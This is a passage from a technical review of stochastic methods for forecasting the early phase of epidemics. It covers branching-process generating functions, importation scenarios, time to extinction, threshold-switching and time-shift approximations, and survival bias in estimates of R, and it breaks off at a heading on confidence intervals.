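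A transmission rate that changes with the date makes this more laborious, because a chain that starts on day 10 has different prospects from one that starts on day 40. The computer then has to fill in a triangular table, with one entry for each combination of start date and elapsed time. For n steps, the work grows like n³. Covering 100 days in quarter-day steps takes on the order of 64 million operations for a single value of s. If nobody transmits for more than 20 days, cutting off the sums there reduces this to about 13 million. (Anyone who programs the method should note that the integral equation printed just before the step-by-step version lacks the −1 in its exponents. The step-by-step version itself includes it.)

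### Recovering the probabilities

Solving the equation gives the value of Q for whichever s one chooses, but not its coefficients, which are the probabilities a forecaster wants. A Fourier transform recovers them from values of Q at M points spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane:

P(I(t) = k) ≈ (1/M) Σ Q(t, e^(2πij/M)) e^(−2πijk/M), with j running from 0 to M − 1

For the small example f(s) with M = 4, the points are 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1. At these points, f equals 1, −0.1 + 0.3i, 0.4 and −0.1 − 0.3i. The average of these values is 0.3, the probability of no infections. Multiplying the values by 1, −i, −1 and i, respectively, before averaging gives the probability of one infection, which is also 0.3.

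The number of points, M, must be large enough that M or more cases are very unlikely. Four points are too few for the second generation of the example, which can have four members. Since s⁴ equals 1 at all four points, the transform would add the probability of four cases (0.064) to the probability of none (0.426) and give 49% as the probability of an empty second generation.

Long forecasts of a growing outbreak require too much computation, because each of the M points needs its own solution of the integral equation and M has to double whenever the outbreak doubles. The solutions are independent, so many processors can share the work, but the total still grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. The method suits the first weeks of a growing outbreak, after which a forecaster can switch to deterministic equations. It stays practical for longer when R is below 1, because the case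 numbers stay small.

### The COVID-19 example and its reproduction number

Curran-Sebastian and colleagues apply the method to a COVID-19 outbreak that starts from one case. The infectious period has a gamma distribution with a stated mean of 4.78 days and a standard deviation of 1.98 days, taken from a survey of early British cases. They set k(a) equal to the density ℓ(a) and ρ to 1.5, and describe the result as an R of 1.5.

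The paper's own formula gives an R of only 0.75. The area under k(a) is 1, but a person would have to stay infectious indefinitely for all of it to count towards R, and most people recover partway through. When k equals ℓ, the integral in the formula becomes ∫ ℓ(a)(1 − L(a)) da, the probability that one infectious period lasts longer than another, independent one. This probability is 1/2 for any continuous distribution.

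An R of 0.75 would make extinction certain, but the reported extinction probability is 63%, and the mean number of infectious people reaches 175 on day 60. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues described the baseline the same way in the paper's first version, from May 2024, and in its November revision. Doubling ρ to 3 would raise R to 1.5, but that does not explain the results either. The extinction probability would then be 55% rather than 63%, and r would be about 0.11 per day, whereas the reported outbreak grows from 175 cases to 1,000 in 20.5 days, which implies an r of about 0.085.

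A ρ of about 2.73 reproduces both the extinction probability and the growth rate, and corresponds to an R of about 1.37. The calculations probably used something equivalent. If they scaled every transmission rate by the same factor, each R in the results is about 9% lower than stated. The extinction times reported for outbreaks under control fit these lower values better than the stated ones. This doesn't affect the method, but the figures that follow are best taken as illustrations, and planning for a real outbreak would require recalculating them.

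M also has to grow quickly in this example. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues found 1,000 points sufficient up to day 60 but not for the later outbreak, for which they also ran the calculation with 100,000. Even on day 60, 1,000 seems barely enough. If 63% of outbreaks have died out by then, the surviving outbreaks average about 470 infectious people each. If their sizes are roughly exponentially distributed, as in the SIR model, about 4% of all outbreaks have already passed 1,000.

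### Imported cases

Few outbreaks outside the place where a disease first emerges begin with exactly one case. Travellers keep arriving, and a later arrival may succeed where the first chain of infections died out. Suppose that infectious people arrive at random at the rate λ(t), as a Poisson process, and that each starts an independent outbreak. If nobody is infectious at time 0, the generating function for the total number of infectious people is

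F(t, s) = exp(∫₀ᵗ λ(u) [Q(t − u, s) − 1] du)

The reasoning is the same as for the infections caused by one person, because the rest of the world acts like a single infectious person who never recovers. If n people are already infectious at time 0, we multiply F by Q(t, s)ⁿ. If travellers arrive in groups, such as families, we replace Q inside the integral with h(Q), where h is the generating function of the group size.

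The formula implies that if a chain dies out with probability q, the arrivals that start a lasting outbreak form a Poisson process with rate λ(1 − q). The table applies this to the paper's six importation scenarios, using the reported q of 63%. The last column gives the probability that no arrival up to day 30 starts a lasting outbreak.

| Scenario | Arrivals per day, λ(t) | Expected arrivals by day 30 | No lasting outbreak from them |
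|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant | 0.2 | 6.0 | 11% |
| 2. Constant, higher | 0.5 | 15.0 | 0.4% |
| 3. Rising | 0.2e^(0.02t) | 8.2 | 5% |
| 4. Falling | 0.2e^(−0.02t) | 4.5 | 19% |
| 5. Stopped on day 15 | 0.2, then 0 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 6. Two sources | 0.05e^(−0.02t) + 0.01e^(−0.2t) | 1.2 | 65% |

(The sixth scenario has misprinted labels, and the table shows the most literal reading, in which both sources decline.)

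Curran-Sebastian and colleagues compared how long outbreaks took to reach 100 infectious people. Changing R affected this time more than changing importation did, and a higher R made the time more predictable. They conclude that border controls alone are unlikely to prevent an outbreak, even in scenarios 4 and 5, where importation eventually stops. *Probability of Extinction and Peak Time for Multi-Type Epidemics*, a related study of new COVID-19 variants, likewise describes border restrictions as having limited effect in delaying the arrival of cases.

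In scenario 1, the average wait for an arrival that starts a lasting outbreak is 1/(0.2 × 0.37), or 13.5 days. Raising the arrival rate to 0.5 shortens the wait to 5.4 days, and the extra arrivals afterwards save some more time. Growing from one case to 100 then takes about 54 days when r is 0.085. Reducing transmission by about 14% would halve r, doubling those 54 days, and would also make each arrival less likely to start an outbreak.

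However, the result depends on which border policies one compares. If authorities permanently cut arrivals from 0.2 to 0.02 per day, the average wait for a lasting outbreak would rise from 13.5 days to 135. Scenario 4 performs much worse because about ten infectious people arrive before importation fades, and the probability that all their chains die out is only 2.5%. In scenario 5, the border closes completely after an expected three arrivals, which leaves a one-in-three chance of no lasting outbreak. The average time to 100 cases does not reflect this chance.

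Imported cases also affect the estimate of R. It is a mistake to remove them from the data because they caught the disease elsewhere, since they infected some of the local cases. Without them, the local cases appear to have infected more people than they did. *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic in New Zealand, shows that fitting a model to local cases alone overestimates R for this reason.

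### Time to extinction after an intervention

Once control measures bring R below 1, an outbreak without further imports is certain to die out, and planners need to know how long the measures have to last. Calculating this takes much less computation than calculating the full distribution, because the probability of no cases is Q(t, 0), which needs one value of s instead of thousands. The Fourier transform is unnecessary, and the size of the outbreak hardly affects the computing time.

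Suppose that the measures begin at time T and that the outbreak is still going at that point. The probability that it has ended by a later time t is

[Q(t, 0) − Q(T, 0)] / [1 − Q(T, 0)]

The subtraction and division exclude outbreaks that died out before the intervention and so needed no measures.

In the COVID-19 example, Curran-Sebastian and colleagues first consider measures that start on day 30. They give R as 0.6 under stronger measures and 0.9 under weaker ones, so the outbreak shrinks on average in both cases. The overall probability of extinction passes 95% by day 64 with the stronger measures, but not until day 113 with the weaker ones, which therefore have to last 83 days instead of 34. These probabilities cover all outbreaks that start from a single case, including those that end before day 30. A health department that knows its outbreak is still going on day 30 would have to wait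 longer for the same confidence.

In another modelled example, an intervention on day 60 lowers R to 0.75. Outbreaks still going at that point end on day 117 on average, and 95% of them end between days 80 and 156. This interval is almost symmetrical around the mean, so a government that planned to lift its measures on day 117 would find some infections remaining about half the time. To be 97.5% sure that none remained, it would have to wait until day 156, 96 days after the measures began. Some of this spread comes from differences in the size of the outbreaks on day 60, which a real health department would partly know.

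Nobody could also observe on day 156 that the outbreak is over, because the calculation counts all infectious people, including undetected ones, and transmission can continue during a period without reported cases. If infectious travellers keep arriving, local extinction is only temporary, and each new arrival could start a large outbreak once the measures are lifted.

### Direct simulation

Another method is to simulate many outbreaks and count how often each case number occurs. For each infected person, a program draws an infectious period and then the times at which that person infects others. It repeats this for everyone infected until the outbreak ends or reaches the last day of interest. Writing such a program takes much less mathematics than the integral equation, and details such as contact tracing are easy to add. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues used simulations to check their calculations.

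*Importation of Alpha and Delta variants during the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Switzerland* is a typical application. It reports 10,000 simulations each for outbreaks starting with 1, 10 and 100 imported cases. Each run used its own value of R, drawn from between 1.05 and 1.15, and the model included superspreading.

With 10,000 runs, the estimated probability of an event whose true probability is 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is precise enough for most decisions about outbreaks. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur once on average, and a third or more of such experiments would not produce it at all. The generating function has no sampling error, but it has small errors from the time steps and the choice of M.

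Speed matters more when a forecaster has to repeat the calculation for many possible parameter values. Boudreau and St-Onge estimated R from four weeks of simulated case reports, once with generating functions and once by running simulations and keeping the parameter values that best matched the data. The results were similar, but on the same laptop chip the generating functions took about 0.3 seconds and the simulations about 3.5 minutes. Their branching process leaves out the depletion of susceptible people, which their simulations include. In an epidemic starting from about 100 infected people in a population like California's, the average numbers of infectious people in the two models took 91 days to differ by 5%.

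Boudreau and St-Onge get this speed by calculating only the means, variances and covariances of the case counts from the derivatives of the generating function, then fitting a lognormal or normal distribution to them. A Fourier transform would be impractical because their model has five age groups, each with latent and infectious people, so its generating function has ten variables. Using 1,000 points for each variable would require 10³⁰ evaluations. Their approximation worked well for forecasts in their tests, but they warn that these smooth distributions represent low case counts poorly. This affected estimates of R from daily counts more than estimates from weekly totals. When an outbreak has only one or two cases, the distribution of later case counts has a large probability at zero and a long tail, which a mean and a variance cannot describe. At that stage, the full generating function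 or a direct simulation is the better choice.

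## How is the random early phase joined to a deterministic forecast?

A forecast that runs to the peak has to combine a random model with deterministic equations, because calculating the full distribution of case numbers takes too much computation once an outbreak is large, and deterministic equations are unreliable while it is small. The switching method uses the random model until a set number of people are infectious and then starts the deterministic equations, so the time of the switch varies between outbreaks. The time-shift method solves the deterministic equations only once, from the first case, and then moves the whole curve earlier or later by a random amount.

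### The switching method

Let I* be the switching threshold, the number of infectious people at which the projection changes from the random to the deterministic model. The first-passage time, T, is the random time at which an outbreak first reaches I*. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the threshold I*.
2. Calculate the distribution of T among outbreaks that survive.
3. Solve the deterministic equations from I* infectious people to beyond the peak.
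4. Draw many values of T and start a copy of the solution at each one.

The peak then comes at T plus a fixed delay. These steps describe only surviving outbreaks, so a complete forecast must also include the probability of extinction. One solution is enough if nothing in the model depends on the date, but if a control measure starts on a fixed date, the model must be solved separately for each value of T.

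In the SIR model, the deterministic equations can be started from the number of infectious people alone. The model that Morris and colleagues tested also needs the number of people in a latent stage, who are infected but not yet infectious. During exponential growth, there are about nine latent people for every ten infectious ones. Starting the equations with I* infectious people and no latent ones would make the predicted peak four and a half days too late. With a general infectivity profile, the forecaster must specify how long ago each current case was infected. The usual solution is to assume that infections had been growing at the rate r for some time before the switch.

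### How high to set the threshold

*Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* uses two criteria to decide when an outbreak is large enough. The probability q(t) that it has died out by time t should have almost stopped rising, which means that nearly all the outbreaks that will die out early have already done so. The coefficient of variation of the case numbers, their standard deviation divided by their mean, should also be nearly constant. In the SIR branching process starting from one case, this is

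c(t) = √[(1 − e^(−rt)) × (R + 1)/(R − 1)]

It levels off because large and small outbreaks eventually grow at the same rate. The threshold is the mean number of infectious people when both criteria are first met.

For an R of 2 and a mean infectious period of seven days, the paper puts the switch at day 34 and the threshold at 125. Its stated rule is to switch once both quantities are within 0.001 of their limits, but that would delay the switch until day 47, when the mean is about 870. Day 34 is when both quantities begin to change by less than 0.001 per day. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues use this kind of rule for the general branching process, requiring the extinction probability to rise by less than 0.001 per day.

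A limit on daily change leads to early switching for slow diseases. With an R of 1.5 and a ten-day infectious period, it gives a threshold of only 56, even though chance affects such an outbreak more. The randomness in timing that remains after the switch is a more informative measure. By the earlier formula for outbreaks that start with many cases, the standard deviation of the remaining time shift is about 1.1 days for the threshold of 125 and 6.0 days for the threshold of 56.

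Ignoring those 1.1 days hardly affects a forecast of the peak date made when there is one case. The total standard deviation is then 9 days, and because independent variances add, the ignored part is only about 1.5% of the total variance. Ignoring it matters more when forecasting next month's cases from a known 125 infectious people today, because the same remaining randomness gives the number of cases a standard deviation of about 15%.

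The threshold also has an upper limit, because the branching process doesn't account for the depletion of susceptible people. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues recommend staying below the square root of the population, which in a city of ten million is about 3,160, well above 125. In a town of 10,000 people the square root is 100, so the two limits conflict, and simulating the full random model is safer.

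### The distribution of first-passage times

Let F(t) be the probability that at most I* people are infectious at time t. F(t) includes outbreaks that have died out, so the probability that an outbreak is still going and has more than I* infectious people is 1 − F(t). The probability that it is still going at all is 1 − q(t). Among outbreaks that are still going, the share above the threshold is therefore

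P(T ≤ t, given survival) ≈ [1 − F(t)]/[1 − q(t)]

F(t) can come from the generating-function calculation or any other method that gives the distribution of case numbers. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues print 1 − F(t)/q(t) instead, which cannot be a probability because F(t) is at least as large as q(t), so the expression is never positive.

The formula is approximate for two reasons. Some outbreaks that are still going at time t will die out later, although few of these remain by the time most survivors reach the threshold. An outbreak can also cross the threshold and fall back below it, and the formula then counts it as not having crossed. In the SIR example with an R of 2, an outbreak that has passed 125 infectious people spends, on average, only another 80 minutes at or below that number, so the error is too small to matter. The relation is exact for numbers that never fall, and *Stochastic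 First-Passage Theory of HIV Viral Rebound Following Latent Reservoir Reactivation* (2026) uses it in that form for the return of HIV from dormant infected cells.

In the SIR model, the formula has a simple closed form. Majumdar and Rosso (2025), in *Extreme value statistics in a continuous time branching process*, derive the exact distribution of the number of infectious people at any time for an outbreak starting from one case. Substituting it gives

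P(T ≤ t, given survival) ≈ [(1 − e^(−rt))/(1 − e^(−rt)/R)]^I*

With an R of 2 and a threshold of 125, about 61% of surviving outbreaks have passed the threshold by day 34. Majumdar and Rosso also solve the stricter problem of the largest size an outbreak has reached by time t, which accounts for outbreaks that pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Their solution is a Laplace transform in time that would have to be inverted numerically, and using it here would make the timing more accurate by about an hour.

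The mean of T differs from the time at which the mean curve reaches the threshold, a distinction the HIV paper also makes. *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* treats the two as equal. The error is small in its main example, where surviving outbreaks reach 125 on day 33 on average and the mean curve reaches it on day 34. With an R of 1.5 and a ten-day infectious period, however, the two times are about ten days apart because surviving outbreaks run further ahead of the mean. Centring the distribution on the mean curve would then make every predicted peak about ten days late.

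### A city of ten million with an R of 2

The main example in *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* is an SIR epidemic that starts from one case in a city of ten million. R is 2 and the mean infectious period is seven days, so the growth rate r is 1/7 per day and cases double every 4.85 days. The deterministic equations take about 78 days to go from 125 infectious people to the peak, when about 1.5 million are infectious. The mean peak date is close to day 111.

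The paper calculates the first-passage time with two approximations. The first is the Feller diffusion, which treats the number of infectious people as a continuous quantity, I, that changes according to

dI = rI dt + √((β + γ)I) dB

where dB is a small random step with mean zero and variance dt. Over a short time, the change in I has the same mean and variance as in the branching process. The diffusion also has a known distribution at every time (a non-central chi-squared distribution with zero degrees of freedom), which gives F(t) without simulation. It can even die out, with a probability of 51% here, compared with the branching process's 50%.

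The second approximation works with the square root of I. The size of the random steps no longer depends on the number of cases after this change, and if one also drops a term that is small except near extinction, the result is a Gaussian process, which has a normal distribution at every time. At time t, its mean is e^(rt/2) and its variance is

(e^(rt) − 1)(β + γ)/(4r)

The paper gives the square root's growth rate as r, but it should be r/2, which fits the paper's reported results. A normal distribution includes negative values, but a square root can't be negative, so the calculation uses only the positive ones.

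The table compares the approximations with the closed form. The paper reports widths of 34 and 48 days for the two approximations, and the dates follow from the equations.

| Method | Middle 95% of first-passage times | Middle 95% of peak dates | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | Day 20 to 55 | Day 98 to 133 | 35 days |
| Feller diffusion | Day 20 to 54 | Day 98 to 132 | 34 days |
| Gaussian process | Day 20 to 68 | Day 98 to 146 | 48 days |

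The general result of 4.98/r for outbreaks starting from one case gives 34.9 days, so the Feller diffusion is accurate. (The caption of the paper's own figure describes the band as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That would be only about 28 days wide, so 34 days must be the 95% window mentioned in the text.)

Nearly all the extra width of the Gaussian process's forecast window is on the late side. The process puts 7% of surviving outbreaks past day 55, when the correct share is 2.5%. This happens because discarding its negative values removes only 12% of outbreaks, although 50% really die out. Many outbreaks that should have ended therefore stay in the calculation with very low case numbers and take a long time to grow. A hospital planner using the 48-day window would keep extra beds ready for nearly two weeks longer than necessary.

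The Gaussian process is still useful because it extends easily to models with several types of case or with transmission rates that change over time. It also becomes more accurate as R rises, since fewer outbreaks come close to extinction. *Probability of Extinction and Peak Time for Multi-Type Epidemics* develops a related approximation for the time that an invading COVID-19 variant takes to become established. For a single-type SIR model, the closed form is easier to use and more accurate.

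A forecaster has to add the extinction probability back before giving the window to a planner. On the day of the first case, the forecast would be a 50% chance of no epidemic, a 47.5% chance of a peak between days 98 and 133, and a 2.5% chance of a peak outside that window. Once the outbreak is clearly established, the forecast no longer includes the 50% chance of no epidemic.

### The time-shift method

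Morris and colleagues avoid the threshold altogether. Their method relies on W, the long-run ratio between the size of an outbreak and pure exponential growth, and has these steps:

1. Solve the deterministic equations once, starting from the actual number of cases.
2. Calculate the distribution of W for outbreaks that survive.
3. Draw values of W and convert each into a time shift, τ = (log W − log E[W])/r.
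4. Move the deterministic curve earlier by τ days, or later if τ is negative.

For the city of ten million, the single deterministic solution peaks on day 112. Among surviving outbreaks, W has an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so the middle 95% of its values run from 0.051 to 7.4. These limits give time shifts of −21 and +14 days, which move the peak to day 133 and day 98 respectively. The switching method gives the same range because T is close to (log I* − log W)/r, so the randomness in both methods comes from W.

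In more complicated models W has no such simple distribution. Morris and colleagues calculate it from its moments, the means of W, W², W³ and so on, which come from a sequence of linear equations. In the SIR model starting from one case, the equation for the nth moment, M(n), is

(n − 1) r M(n) = β Σ C(n, k) M(k) M(n − k), with k running from 1 to n − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. M(1) is 1, and with an R of 2 this gives 4 for the second moment and 24 for the third. The moments are the ingredients of a power series for the Laplace transform of W, φ(θ), which is the mean of e^(−θW):

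φ(θ) = 1 − θ + 2θ² − 4θ³ + …

A computer can recover the distribution of W from its Laplace transform, but it needs values of φ at large θ, and this series converges only when θ is smaller than 1/2. Morris and colleagues get around this by using the way an outbreak branches. After a time h, the first case has been replaced by some number of infectious people, each of whom starts an independent copy of the outbreak. The copies start h later, which scales down their contributions to W by e^(−rh). Hence

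φ(θ) = f(φ(θe^(−rh)))

where f is the generating function of the number of infectious people after time h. Each use of this equation replaces θ with a smaller value. In the example, 26 steps of one day reduce a θ of 10 to about 0.24, where the series works. The program evaluates the series there and applies f 26 times to get back to φ(10).

In tests on the model with a latent stage, using three moments produced false oscillations in the distribution, and using more than 15 made little further difference. Morris and colleagues chose 30. Changing the time step between 0.1 and 5 days hardly affected the results. In a faster model of a virus multiplying inside the body, however, the calculation failed with a step of 1 but not with a step of 0.1, so the step has to suit the speed of the process.

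Morris and colleagues also offer a shortcut: fit a generalised gamma distribution, which has three parameters, so that its first five moments match those of W among surviving outbreaks as closely as possible. In the SIR model, this gave the cumulative probabilities to within about one part in a billion, while the series method was off by up to 0.00015. That test favours the shortcut, because the exact answer is an exponential distribution, which belongs to the generalised gamma family. The shortcut has no such advantage in the model with a latent stage, but its results still agreed closely with simulations. Morris and colleagues warn that it may miss very long tails, and recommend checking it against the series method.

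Both ways of calculating W assume that people leave each stage of the infection at a constant rate, which makes the durations exponentially distributed. Morris and colleagues expect other distributions to require harder integrals. The switching method works with any distribution of infectious periods as long as the forecaster can calculate F(t), so it suits the general branching process better. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues tested the switching method in their COVID-19 example by calculating the distribution of first-passage times to 1,000 infectious people directly, then comparing it with the distribution for their threshold of 175 moved forward by 20.5 days. The two were nearly the same, so most of the random variation in timing had arisen by the time the outbreak reached 175.

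Two later papers apply time shifts to infections within a single person, where the model tracks cells and virus particles instead of people. *Random time-shift approximation enables hierarchical Bayesian inference of mechanistic within-host viral dynamics* (2025) uses them to fit models to large sets of viral measurements, which would be slow if every fit required random simulations. *Bayesian inference for disease transmission models informed by viral dynamics* (2026) also generates individual viral trajectories by shifting one deterministic curve.

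A pure time shift leaves the height of the peak unchanged, which is realistic only in a large population. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) changes both the timing and the height of the deterministic curve. It samples the two changes jointly because later peaks tended to be lower in its simulations. Changing both makes the method more realistic for small populations, but their joint distribution comes from simulating the full random model, which removes much of the saving in computing time.

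### Accuracy and run time

Simulating the entire random epidemic is the standard test of these methods, but it is slow because the computer must generate millions of infections and recoveries one at a time. *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* therefore uses as its main benchmark 100,000 simulations of the branching process, each stopped at the threshold or at extinction. It also checks the peak dates against 1,000 simulations of the full SIR epidemic, and the distributions agree closely.

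The Feller formula was the most accurate approximation at almost every threshold tested. At large thresholds, both it and the Gaussian process were closer to the benchmark than a set of 1,000 simulations. The paper measures closeness partly by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and reports values below 0.0001 for the Gaussian process at thresholds above 125. Such low values are hard to reconcile with a window 13 days too wide. The excess of outbreaks past day 55 alone makes the ordinary divergence at least 0.02, so the widths of the windows are a safer way to compare the approximations.

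The paper also reports how long it takes to calculate the first-passage distribution under three versions of the threshold rule, each ten times as strict as the last. It states only one of the three thresholds, 125, but the other two can be calculated from the rule.

| Method | Threshold 125 | About 1,240 | About 12,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations of the branching process | 21 minutes | 75 minutes | 5.5 hours |
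| 100,000 simulations of the Feller diffusion | 1.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Feller formula | 25 seconds | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Gaussian process | 7 seconds | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

The largest time savings in the table are at the highest threshold, which is above the recommended limit of 3,160 for this city, so forecasters should probably avoid it. At a threshold of 125, a simulation takes 21 minutes, which is fast enough for a single forecast. Speed matters more when the parameters are uncertain and the calculation has to be repeated for, say, 1,000 sets of values. On the same computer, that would take two weeks by simulation, seven hours with the Feller formula and two hours with the Gaussian process.

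The time-shift method is faster still. On a laptop, Morris and colleagues took about 0.4 milliseconds to evaluate the distribution of W once with the longest time step they tested, and about 14 milliseconds with the shortest. Once they had fitted the generalised gamma distribution, drawing a value from it took about a microsecond. These times are not directly comparable with those in the table, which cover an entire first-passage distribution, but generating a thousand epidemic curves requires only one deterministic solution and a thousand random numbers.

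Separating the random and deterministic parts also lets modellers change the model of the later epidemic with little extra computation. The same 2024 paper adds variation in people's susceptibility to the R = 2 example. The early branching process is unchanged, so the first-passage times stay the same and only the deterministic equations need replacing. The mean peak moves from day 111 to day 106, and about a million fewer people are infectious at the peak. Checking this with just 1,000 simulations of the full random model took more than six days.

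### Hybrid simulation

Neither method can predict when an epidemic will end, because both finish with deterministic equations in which infections never reach zero. This becomes a serious problem if immunity wears off, because infections in the model may fall to a tiny fraction of one person and then start a second wave when enough people are susceptible again. Ecologists call this the "atto-fox" problem, after models in which a population recovers from around 10⁻¹⁸ of an animal.

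A hybrid simulation can return to the random model when numbers fall. *A hybrid framework for compartmental models enabling simulation-based inference* (Germano, Zarebski and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called Jump-Switch-Flow. It gives each group in the model, such as susceptible or infectious people, its own threshold. A group at or below its threshold contains a whole number of people and changes by random jumps, while a larger group changes continuously. Any event that involves a small group remains random, even if it also involves a large one. At the start of an outbreak, for example, each infection is a random event that removes one person from the large, continuous group of susceptible people. The infectious group becomes continuous once it passes its threshold and random again if it falls back, so it can reach exactly zero.

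In an ordinary random simulation, the rates stay constant between events, so it is easy to draw the time until the next one. In a hybrid simulation, the continuous groups keep changing between events, and the rates change with them, so the program has to track the rates to calculate when the next event occurs.

Germano and colleagues compared the hybrid method with exact simulation, which generates every event individually, on an epidemic model with births, deaths and waning immunity. Both produced very similar proportions of early extinctions, single epidemics that then died out, and infections that persisted. The distributions of peak dates and total infections also agreed well. Peak heights varied noticeably less in the hybrid simulations because they leave out chance while the groups are large, but the difference was small relative to the peak height. For populations above about 100,000,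 hybrid simulation was much faster than both exact simulation and a common approximation that handles many events in one time step.

One demonstration used 100 days of artificial case data to forecast the following 150 days, including the daily probability that the disease had disappeared. A shifted deterministic curve could not have given that probability. In the forecast, reducing transmission by 30% from day 100 made the disease's disappearance nearly certain.

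Lower thresholds save time but retain less of the randomness, so Germano and colleagues recommend choosing the thresholds with some preliminary simulations. Hybrid simulation is slower than the time-shift method, as Morris and colleagues point out, because every run needs its own random early phase and its own deterministic solution. The extra computation gains little when forecasting the date of a first peak under constant conditions. It is worthwhile when the forecast has to cover the end of the epidemic, or when control measures start on a fixed date, because a hybrid simulation applies the measures to each outbreak at whatever size it has reached.

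## What can the first weeks of data say about the parameters?

Calculating how chance affects the early phase requires values for R and the infectivity profile. For a new disease, a forecaster has to estimate both from the first few cases, which are themselves affected by chance. A fast start may mean that the disease is very contagious, or only that the first patients happened to infect several people quickly.

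Suppose that one infectious person arrives in a city and exactly ten people are infectious ten days later. Under the SIR model with a mean infectious period of five days, the mean number infectious on that day is 2.7 if R is 1.5 and 20 if R is 2.5, so growth was unusually fast in the first case and slower than average in the second. The probability of exactly ten is 1.5% in the first case and 1.4% in the second. Statisticians call the probability of the data, seen as a function of the parameters, the likelihood. Here it peaks at only 2.0%, at an R of about 1.9, so the count is only weak evidence for 1.9 over 1.5 or 2.5.

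At first, more data improve the estimates slowly. A health department might count every infectious person for two weeks while the true R is 1.5. If the count starts at 20 people, chance alone gives the estimated growth rate a 95% range of roughly 0.04 to 0.16 per day, or a doubling time of 4 to 18 days. If it starts at 200, the range of doubling times narrows to 6 to 9 days.

Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2016), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, measured this effect in 10,000 simulated outbreaks with identical parameters. They kept the 58% that reached 50 cases and fitted a growth rate to the next 42 days of each. The true doubling time was 14.6 days, but the middle 95% of the fitted doubling times ran from 11.8 to 20.9 days. The spread was wider when they began fitting at fewer cases.

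The earliest cases are a poor guide to the growth rate r. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) simulated Ebola-like outbreaks, which took an average of 102 days to reach 100 cases, with a standard deviation of 28 days. Growing from 100 to 4,500 cases took about as long, but with a standard deviation of only 10 days.

### Separating R from the infectivity profile

Even an exact measurement of the growth rate r does not determine R if the generation intervals are unknown. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always imply different probabilities for the data. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) applies this definition to single quantities as well as to whole models, because a useful quantity may be identifiable even when the full set of parameters is not. For example,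 early case counts can identify r without identifying R.

In the random SIR model, growth depends on β − γ and the size of the random fluctuations depends on β + γ, so perfect data could in principle separate the two rates. Real counts also fluctuate because of reporting, which hides most of this information. Even without reporting errors, the two rates are hard to separate. Rebuli, Bean and Ross (2018), in *Estimating the basic reproductive number during the early stages*, estimated R and the mean infectious period together from two weeks of simulated daily infections. The two estimates were strongly correlated, with longer infectious periods paired with higher values of R. For some outbreaks with a slow first week and a rapid second one, the search for the best-fitting values did not converge.

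Forecasters usually get around this by using knowledge from elsewhere, such as the generation interval of a related virus. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution, which the likelihood then reweights. Mohammed, Karami and Chowell (2025), in *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models*, found that Bayesian fits did better than frequentist ones when many infections went unreported, though they tested only deterministic models. With so few data, however, the prior can determine the estimate. For example, estimates of R for the hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship clustered near whatever upper limit the modellers allowed.

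### Survival bias

People estimate R from outbreaks that survived long enough to be noticed, and these tend to start fast, partly by chance. An ordinary fit ignores this selection, so it tends to overestimate R.

An analyst who would never have seen the outbreak if it had died out should correct for this by calculating the probability of ten infectious people on day ten among only the outbreaks that survive.

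| R | Outbreaks that survive | Ten infectious people, among all outbreaks | Ten infectious people, among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

Without the correction, the count is twice as probable with an R of 2.5 as with an R of 1.2. With the correction, an R of 1.2 fits better than 2.5, and the best estimate of R falls from about 1.9 to 1.7.

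Rebuli and colleagues build this condition into the random model by changing its rates. When i people are infectious, they multiply the infection rate by the ratio of two success probabilities, one for an outbreak with i + 1 infectious people and one for an outbreak with i. They adjust the recovery rate in the same way. For survival in the branching process, the success probability is 1 − (1/R)^i. A single infectious person then cannot recover before infecting someone, and infects others at the rate β + γ instead of β. With an R of 1.2, that is 83% faster than in the ordinary model. With ten infectious people, the difference is only 3%, which explains why the bias fades as an outbreak grows. (In their calculations, success means eventually passing 50 infections, because daily case counts record infections but not recoveries.)

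In simulations with a true R of 1.2 or 1.4, with 1,000 outbreaks for each of several settings, ignoring survival gave estimates of R about 0.3 higher on average than conditioning on it, although the paper's introduction puts the difference at 0.2. Ignoring survival also raised the predicted share of the population that would eventually catch the disease by a median of 13 to 26 percentage points, depending on the true R and the estimation method. Conditioning only on reaching 20 infections removed less of the bias, because at such a low R an outbreak can still easily die out after that.

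These figures are differences between two estimates, so neither measures the error relative to the true value. The conditioned estimates are probably still too high, because the correction accounts for the outbreak having taken off but not for how quickly it grew. Rebuli and colleagues kept only simulated outbreaks that passed 50 infections within two weeks. With an R of 1.2 and their three-day infectious period, about 5% of outbreaks from one case do this, while about 18% pass 50 eventually. Real surveillance may select outbreaks in a similar way, since fast-growing clusters are more likely to attract attention.

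The method was also applied to the 2009 influenza pandemic in Western Australia. Conditioned estimates of R stayed between 1 and 1.1 from week to week. The ordinary estimates were higher, especially in the first few weeks, and changed more in response to a spike in the third week. But 53% of the first 102 cases came from the state of Victoria or had a direct link to cases from there, and the model left out imported cases, which also raises its estimates of R.

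### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

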